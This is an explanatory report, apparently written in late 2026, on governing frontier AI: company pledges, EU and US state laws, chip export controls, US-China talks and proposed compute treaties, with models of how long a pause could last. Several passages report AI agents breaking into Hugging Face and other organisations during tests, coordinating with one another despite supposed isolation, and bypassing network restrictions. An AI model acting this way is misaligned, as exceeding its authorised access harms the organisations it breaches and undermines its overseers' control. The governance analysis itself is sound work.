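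Supporters could also negotiate outside the CCW, as other governments did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the Guardian that states can agree a treaty in 15 months. The countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out, but a treaty might still make autonomous weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use. Members might also leave if they felt threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland moved to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

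## What governments and companies have agreed on frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. By early December 2026, neither the leading governments nor the leading companies had agreed to limit how capable these models may become. The measures they have adopted fall into binding rules, voluntary promises and talk:

| Measure | Status | What it does | Main gap |
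| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Makers of the largest models must assess and reduce serious risks | Exempts military uses |
| California and New York laws | Binding | Companies publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Small fines |
| US chip export controls | Binding on sellers | Give China fewer advanced chips | Do not limit American models |
| Companies' safety policies | Voluntary | Set conditions for building and releasing models | Each company can rewrite its own |
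| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies accept internal controls and outside auditors | No penalties |
| US-China dialogue | Talk | The two governments exchange views and warn of incidents | Nobody has defined an incident |

### Competition between companies and between states

AI companies compete for customers, investors and researchers, while states compete for the military and economic advantages they expect from AI. A government that wants its country to win is reluctant to slow its own companies down, and those companies can point to foreign rivals when they oppose regulation.

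In 2023 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. The next year, at a summit in Seoul, Anthropic and fifteen other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits that they set themselves.

Anthropic dropped its own pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI had similarly said in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

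Dafoe's theory would predict this. Keeping the pledge had not put Anthropic out of business, so the company was adapting to a threat that had not yet materialized. Competition may not be the only reason, because a company can hardly know in advance what safeguards a future model will need. But an exception that depends on a competitor's position is hard to explain without competition.

### Break-ins and pauses

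In July 2026, AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI had been testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.) METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

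OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company paused part of its training for two weeks and held its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

In late September OpenAI went further and paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had bypassed network restrictions on 20 September, while AP linked it to agents that had probed American government websites in the summer. OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

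By then, the pace of development was being debated publicly. Employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to the first proposal. ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right".

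Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a coordinated slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own. President Trump rejected new guardrails within two days of the essay. Anthropic and OpenAI had committed only to giving evaluators access, which doesn't require either company to slow down.

Coordinating the pace of AI development would also raise a problem under American antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. A joint slowdown by a few leading companies could protect their own market position as well as the public, so they would probably need the government's permission.

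### Is a company's pause evidence of restraint?

A company that pauses briefly falls only slightly behind its competitors. Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months. If one company stops development for two weeks while its competitors continue, their models will be able to complete tasks about 8 per cent longer than its own can. If it stops for six months, the tasks will be nearly three times as long. A company might therefore accept a two-week pause but refuse a six-month one, though these numbers are only illustrative.

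The August pauses required little competitive sacrifice. OpenAI began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after restarting its largest training run. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a larger sacrifice, because Google announced a new frontier model two days after the news came out. But customers may not want a model that goes beyond its instructions, so a company with no competitors might have held it back too.

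I think the pauses are good evidence that a company can stop quickly after a specific failure, but they only weakly suggest that it would let a rival overtake it. Brief pauses are consistent with competition theory, so they are weak evidence against it. A better test would be whether a company stayed paused for six months while a competitor released something better. The Salvation Army's match factory in London used safer materials for about ten years, but other makers kept using white phosphorus until it became illegal.

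### Binding rules in Europe and the American states

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever their makers are based. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Makers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

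Makers of new models have had these duties since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In July 2026 the EU postponed separate rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028.

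The EU uses access to its market to change what is profitable, while leaving companies free to compete. Its law does not limit how capable AI can be and exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it has almost no effect on competition between states.

California's law took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of risks from models they use only internally, which matters because the summer's break-ins happened during tests. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

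The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation, which would hardly affect a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. States that regulate AI do have one advantage over the states that tried to restrict child labour. A cotton mill could leave North Carolina and keep selling there, but an AI company that moves to Texas probably remains subject to California's law if it wants customers in California.

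Trump wants to remove state AI laws and in December 2025 ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026. A company may want national rules because they would also bind its competitors, as DuPont wanted with rules on CFCs, or because a weak federal law could replace stronger state laws.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

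The accord covers most of the leading American developers, so none of them has to worry that it alone is paying for auditors. But it may change little, because large companies already have auditors and board committees, and Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit evaluators two weeks earlier. As in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's objection, companies may comply because the accord requires little more than they had already planned. No Chinese company signed it.

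### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Unlike everything else in the table, these rules hinder a rival without limiting the country that imposes them. Trump relaxed them in December 2025 by allowing licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, which was no longer the company's best. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, Reuters reported.

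Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips in other countries. The Commerce Department acted to restrict this on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that sellers now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

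The rule could have a large effect. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, about two-fifths in total. The forecast predates the rule, whose effect will depend on enforcement.

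Supporters of the controls argue that the controls give the United States leverage. A country with a comfortable lead has room to be careful and has something to offer in a negotiation. Hughes secured the 1922 naval treaty partly because Japan and Britain could not afford the race he was threatening.

Opponents argue that the controls push China to make its own chips, after which the leverage disappears. Trump partly agrees, telling reporters on 20 November, "If we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves," according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, but he thought they were probably many years behind. If he is right, the leverage will last for some time, though he has a political interest in saying so.

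The first section's calculation suggests a further difficulty, which is that export controls can make the weaker side readier to agree to restraint and the stronger side less so. Suppose that for each side racing alone is worth 10 (T), mutual restraint 3 (R) and a mutual race 1 (P), and that a breach is found after one period. Each side must then value the next period at least 0.78 times as much as the present one for restraint to hold. If export controls cut China's payoff from racing alone to 6 and its payoff from a mutual race to 0, its threshold falls to 0.50. But if the controls also raise what the United States expects from a mutual race to 2.5, the American threshold rises to 0.93. If the United States comes to expect 3 or more from a mutual race, it has no reason to agree to restraint, however much it values the future.

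A country could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade ban by joining the treaty. The United States has not offered to lift its chip controls if China accepts limits on its AI models, so for now the controls work mainly as a way to stay ahead. To use them as leverage, American negotiators would have to specify what China must do to have them lifted.

Domestic politics makes that harder. Hindustan Times reports that the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections and allegations of Chinese spying connected to Nvidia strengthened the case for tighter rules. Trump has meanwhile suggested that China might buy Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years.

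China has so far responded mildly. It called the November rule a violation of what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China needs to stop "this spiral of additional export controls" and that reimposing limits on rare earths would wreck the trade truce.

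### The US-China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held one round of government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Two years later, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, China's foreign ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security, according to War on the Rocks (2026).

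After Xi visited Washington later that month, each government published its own account. In the American account, the two countries establish a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and agree to form a channel for communicating about "SI incidents". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version, which is the same in substance but calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and places the next exchange "in November 2026".

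*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides also agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese list of outcomes does not mention the term. This difference is harmless while Washington uses the term for all AI, but a later administration might return to the usual meaning, AI far beyond human ability, and argue that the channel covers only that.

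In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. This is more ambitious than the two September texts, neither of which mentions testing. Shared methods would be useful even between rivals, since a Chinese company that finds a dangerous flaw before release protects Americans too. But a detailed test for hacking skills could also teach the other side how to improve those skills.

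It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and that conversation may have been the promised exchange. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, about safety risks and human control, and does not mention a session of the dialogue.

English-language news had reported no separate meeting of officials by the end of the month. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced on 19 November that the Board of Trade, which the two leaders had also set up, had met by video six days earlier. Governments may prefer to keep AI talks private, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that officials did not meet.

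The day after he returned, Trump said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" on AI, though in September he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What would count as an incident

Neither government has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a warning would contain. Just before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements also did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

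A channel between governments can't work faster than the companies that supply the information. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If they had attacked a Chinese company instead, the American government could not have given Beijing a reliable explanation for a week. In the meantime, Chinese officials would have had to decide whether the attack was an accident or an American operation.

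A government that warns another about an incident may also have to reveal what a model can do and how its safeguards failed. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem in arms inspections. The two governments could limit what they reveal by agreeing in advance on a short list of facts to share, such as when the incident began, which networks it affected and whether it is still going on.

### Cold War precedents

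War on the Rocks compares the dialogue to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that rivals took to avoid misunderstandings without limiting their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and American leaders used it during the Middle Eastern wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the two countries added permanent nuclear risk reduction centres. The centres' work was extended to cyber incidents in 2013, and in 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

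The comparison is fair because both sides want to avoid an accidental war. War on the Rocks mentions an AI-generated false intelligence report that nearly led to war between the United States and China during American operations against Iran in the spring of 2026. It also cites research in which some language models tended towards nuclear options in simulated crises. Both governments could want a way to correct such a mistake even if neither trusts the other's intentions.

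But the Cold War measures were more specific. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep their ships clear of one another and banned them from simulating attacks by aiming guns at the other side's vessels. The two navies met every year to go over complaints. The governments that signed the agreement owned the ships, whereas companies own the most capable AI models. Naval officers could also recognise a near-collision, but nobody has agreed on what the equivalent would be for AI.

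A channel also helps only if both sides use it. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement in 2023, after invading Ukraine. Such measures tend to lapse when relations are worst, so the first test of the AI channel will be whether it still works after the next round of chip controls.

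### Why neither government wants to slow down

Trump's main reason is that he expects the winner of the AI race to gain a great deal. After Shenzhen he said the United States was first and China second, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). VOA reports that he also regards the technology as "almost completely good" and opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of it. Bessent instead argues that American companies need to keep their lead because it is the best protection against cyberattacks that use dangerous Chinese models.

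These are reasons for the United States not to slow down alone. Bessent's argument would be much weaker if China slowed down too, but Trump's would not, because a leader who expects to win a very large prize may refuse even a mutual limit that he could fully verify.

Some Americans disagree with both men. In late November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might lose control of AI far more capable than themselves. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development.

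Beijing talks less about winning and more about development. Its foreign ministry wants the two countries to both promote AI and improve its governance. Xi said in September that they should draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. China's latest five-year plan calls for it to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, which is hard to reconcile with slowing down.

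Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade quoted in Global Times, thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. A slowdown agreed now would probably preserve that advantage by holding China in second place. China rejects nuclear limits on similar grounds, and Japan's admirals never accepted the smaller share that the naval treaties gave them.

### Summits and the United Nations

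Larger meetings have produced agreements with more signatories but weaker terms. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. By then the American government was warning other countries against too much regulation.

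In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI and a yearly dialogue open to every member state. China has long wanted the UN to lead on AI, while the United States rejects international control of the technology. The panel can publish evidence that both governments might use, but it can't inspect a company or limit a model.

Altman and Amodei warned the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that AI could endanger everyone, AP reported. The council is the only UN body that can impose binding obligations on all countries, but the United States and China can each veto such obligations.

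## Proposals for limiting frontier AI and how they could be checked

Researchers have proposed several ways to limit how capable frontier AI may become, or at least who can have it. Two of the most detailed proposals are a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and "Plan A" from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. MIRI is an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction.

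| Design | Who must comply | What it forbids | Who checks | What follows a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-proliferation with norms of use | Mainly countries without frontier AI | Acquiring it, and some uses by countries that have it | Exporters, intelligence agencies, perhaps inspectors | Loss of chips, sanctions |
| Single international project | All countries | Advanced AI work outside the project | The project's members | Joint action by members |
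| Moratorium (MIRI) | The US and China, then everyone | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | A technical body and national intelligence agencies | Sanctions, then disruption |
| Shared ceiling (Plan A) | The US and China, then others | Models above a limit that rises over time | Auditors from the other side | The other side resumes development |
| Threatened sabotage | Nobody formally | A bid for dominance through AI | Intelligence agencies | Cyberattacks, perhaps air strikes |

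### Limiting who has the technology

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager argue in *International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence* that only one kind of international arrangement has a strong record with powerful military technologies. That kind limits who may have the technology and sets norms for how its owners use it, as governments have done with nuclear weapons. Under such an arrangement for AI, the leading countries would control chip exports, protect their models from theft and accept norms such as human control over nuclear launches.

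This design requires little of the United States and China, so it is the easiest for them to accept, but it leaves them free to race each other. AI is also harder to contain than nuclear material because a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone can copy. Companies have already published the weights of strong models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and nobody can take them back.

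### One project for everyone

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023 that a multinational consortium should be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits. The proposal deliberately does not address whether governments would agree to this.

Any large training run outside the consortium would be a breach, so inspectors, like those in the 1946 plan for atomic energy, would not have to judge anyone's intentions. That plan also proposed spreading the work among several countries, but doing so would protect a model less well than a nuclear plant, because a thief could copy all of the model's weights from a single site. The consortium's directors would also have no competitor to restrain them, and the United States would have to share a lead that its president expects to be decisive.

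### MIRI's draft moratorium

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft agreement, which would forbid any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and could use only methods on an approved list. Companies could add no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training to an existing model. The 10²⁴ limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU's strictest duties begin. DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴) both exceeded the draft's limit.

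The draft also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. The agreement could last for decades, until researchers have a long record of solving alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips. If sanctions failed to stop a dangerous project, members could disrupt it by other means.

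Under MIRI's draft, an executive council would run the agreement by consensus, at first with only the United States and China as members. The draft's governance article also has the council approve challenge inspections, so each country seems able to block an inspection of its own sites, which no single country can do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft relies on each country's own intelligence agencies to make up for this, but satellites can't show what a chip is calculating.

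Scher and colleagues say the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but concede that the political will does not exist. They suggest starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement. They also estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### Plan A's shared ceiling

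The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies keep developing and selling AI, but only in monitored data centres and below a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment.

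Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the plan, gives reasons not to stop AI development for longer. Agreements break down, hidden projects get more time, and better technology eventually lets small groups build dangerous systems. Delay also prolongs other dangers that AI might help to reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree most sharply about research. MIRI would restrict dangerous research, while the AI Futures Project's Plan A would make AI research public so that no company or government could hide a breakthrough. A publication requirement is easier to enforce than a restriction on research, but it could give everyone a method for developing AI with far fewer chips. MIRI's restriction would avoid that danger if it worked, but inspectors would have to find out what researchers are thinking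 about, and interviews and whistleblowers are weak tools for that.

MIRI expects monitoring to be manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That expectation may already be out of date, since *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes AI coding agents as crucial to AI engineering. Inspectors can't learn much by interviewing an agent that its owner can delete.

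### Why training compute is the usual handle

A government could try to limit AI by restricting ideas, data, skilled people or computing power. People can copy ideas and data without leaving a trace. Measuring a model's abilities comes too late, because somebody has to train the model first, and nobody can reliably predict its abilities beforehand.

Training compute is easier to control because it requires physical chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and few factories can make them. The chips are expensive, and large clusters need a lot of electricity and cooling. An inspector can estimate the largest possible training run from the number of chips, their speed and the time available. Nvidia's H100 chip performs up to 989 trillion operations a second in a common number format. At half that speed, 1,000 H100s would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days.

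### Counting and inspecting chips

MIRI and the AI Futures Project propose similar steps:

- Inspectors at chip factories record what each factory makes and where it goes.
- Governments trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, satellite images, informers and their intelligence agencies.
- Owners move the chips to registered data centres. MIRI would let nobody keep more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, anywhere else.
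- Inspectors or devices on the site check what the chips are doing.

The last step is the hardest because the same chip can train a new model or run an existing one (inference). Large training runs need very fast connections between chips, so inspectors could restrict those connections in data centres meant only for inference.

Inspectors could also check a company's account of its training. In a 2023 proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights they were working on. The company would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat parts of the run to see whether the results matched the saved copies. They could examine a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If 1 per cent of the chips in a data centre had taken part in a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would include at least one with 95 per cent probability.

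An inspector who can do this may also see a company's methods, its customers' data or a government's military work. The economic value of AI makes this worse, because the same data centre may serve banks, hospitals and an army. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between seeing enough to check compliance and seeing too much. A list of unfinished work for *Plan A* includes privacy-preserving audits and equipment that would restrict existing chips to inference. The necessary monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare, by Astral Codex Ten's estimate.

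Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues also argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that early research could make inspections cheaper and less threatening to security. They are more pessimistic about regulating AI in mobile devices such as weapons, so a treaty on data centres would probably not cover most autonomous weapons.

### What inspectors could miss

Sampling works only on chips that inspectors know about. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent could still provide a lot of computing power. If a country had the equivalent of a million H100s, it would amount to 15,000 of them. At half speed, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 37 hours and 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months.

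Training one forbidden model would not be enough to win the race, though, because a secret project would also need chips for experiments and for running its models. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so a small hidden stock of chips is tolerable under Plan A. It would be a much more serious problem for MIRI, which thinks a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone.

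A limit on training also does little about dangerous models that already exist. Developers can improve a model's results without a large new training run by letting it compute for longer on each question. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model that can cause a catastrophe exists, governments must also control inference (running the model), which requires more intrusive inspections. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents did not cause a catastrophe, but it strengthens the case for covering at least some existing models.

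Finally, the approach assumes that powerful AI needs many chips. A different method of building AI might not need many, and it could go unnoticed until someone had finished a system with it.

### How a compute threshold decays

Even without a new kind of AI, developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a model that takes N FLOP to train today will take N/gᵗ after t years. The table starts with a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP:

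| Yearly improvement | FLOP needed after three years | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Fourfold | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.6 | 5.1 |

If the compute needed to train this model fell threefold each year, a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would no longer cover it after about four years. After eight, someone could train it without asking for approval.

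MIRI uses the threefold rate, which comes from work by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That range means a yearly improvement of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, so sixfold is slightly above it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed in early 2025 that the rate was about fourfold. Both estimates predate the heavy use of AI agents in AI research, which may have raised the rate.

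Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues credit a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving in computing power, equal to roughly two years of progress. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured improvement appears only in large training runs and small models have improved far more slowly. If they are right, thresholds for small groups of chips will last longer than the table suggests.

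Small groups matter because they could train models on the chips a treaty leaves unmonitored. At half speed, 16 H100s would need four years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. If training became three times as efficient each year, after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in 54 days. A treaty could reduce the permitted number of chips at the same rate, but the limit would fall below one chip after two and a half years. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which MIRI considers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. This is its main argument for restricting research as well as chips.

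### How long a pause could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models another way an agreement can weaken. Two countries pause, with the follower six months behind the leader. If the follower secretly resumes, it takes 12 months to catch up, because it makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes.

Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their total computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheats later therefore catches up faster, even though neither country's visible AI has improved. If it starts cheating after 24 months, it catches up in 5.7 months.

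Gan then asks when both governments would prefer to keep the agreement. In the notation of the first section, cheating successfully is worth 3.2 (T), mutual restraint 2.5 (R), a mutual race 1 (P), and holding back while the rival races 0.6 (S). Monitors find a secret programme at an average rate of f times a month, and the other side has w months in which a response would still work. If caught, the cheat ends up in a mutual race. Cheating does not pay when

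f ≥ ln[(T − P)/(R − P)]/w = 0.383/w.

Monitoring also costs each country 27f. A country will pay no more than it gains from the agreement, which is R − P, or 1.5, so f can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The two limits meet when w is 6.9 months:

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (f) | Would both countries pay for it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
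| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If the two countries also verify that they are doing the same safety research, it lasts 25.5 months, because restraint becomes safer and so more valuable. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost prevents it from starting. Plan A's pause is supposed to last about five years.

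Similar rivals have less time. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months. No agreement between them is possible at the standard cost of monitoring.

The direction of these results is more believable than the dates. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says there is no evidence to guide the values countries place on survival and control. If the catastrophe risks match those in the scenario behind the model, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart a very dangerous race, so its threat to respond is not credible. In that case, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

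The standard for monitoring is also low. Monitoring that met it would have only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time at the start of the pause. That is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a government that feared defeat would want far better odds. The analysis includes the money and effort that monitoring takes but not the secrets that inspectors might learn, which would make an agreement even harder to reach.

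But the model assumes a treaty can't change the growth in computing power. MIRI and the AI Futures Project both want inspectors in chip factories, so their proposals could limit chip production as well as track it. If the two countries stopped adding chips during the pause, the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months. Chipmakers would lose a great deal of money, but for a long pause, stopping the growth in chips may matter more than improving inspections.

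### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines whether two self-interested states would want to pause. Each state either races towards superintelligence or pauses. Racing makes a state more likely to get there first, but if a state wins by racing, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe for everyone. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. C is the harm from a catastrophe.

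Let s be the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), and q a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. B measures the speed gained by racing and equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause too when

C ≥ Wq(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1.

If its rival races, it still does better to pause when

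C ≥ sWq(e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

For two equally matched states, the formulas give these results:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race if C is below | Both pause whatever the other does if C is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (winner takes all) | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 (winner takes all) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

When C is between the two values, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and race if it doesn't. A government that sees human extinction as only twice as bad as victory is good would be in this range in the first row. It would need reassurance about the other state more than persuasion to pause, which is a strong argument for verification.

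Unequal rivals may behave differently. With W at 1, σ at 0.1 and an 88 per cent chance that the leader wins if both make the same choice, a C of 2 leads the leader to pause and the laggard to race. The laggard expects to lose if it is careful, so it takes the risk of racing. The previous section's calculation suggested that chip controls could make the weaker side more willing to accept restraint, but it assumed that both sides would keep benefiting equally from restraint. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause only leads to a safer race that the laggard will probably lose. Chinese leaders who expect a pause to keep China in second place would see themselves as the laggard in this model. American negotiators would have to offer China something that changes this, such as a guaranteed share of the benefits.

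Under the formulas above, a mutual pause is easiest to sustain between equal rivals, but in Gan's model equal rivals are the hardest to monitor.

Roussel and colleagues' biggest simplification is to assume that pausing removes all risk. In their model, when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely, so a pause is closer to a careful delay than to a permanent ban. The model also ties the speed gained by racing to the danger. If a government thought racing was just as fast but only 1 per cent risky, C would have to be above about 38, instead of 1.6, to stop it from racing against an equal rival that paused. The result therefore depends heavily on whether leaders believe the 15 per cent risk figure, which comes from surveys of experts who disagree widely.

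The paper argues that governments are becoming more worried, but much of its evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, including a US executive order on AI safety that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

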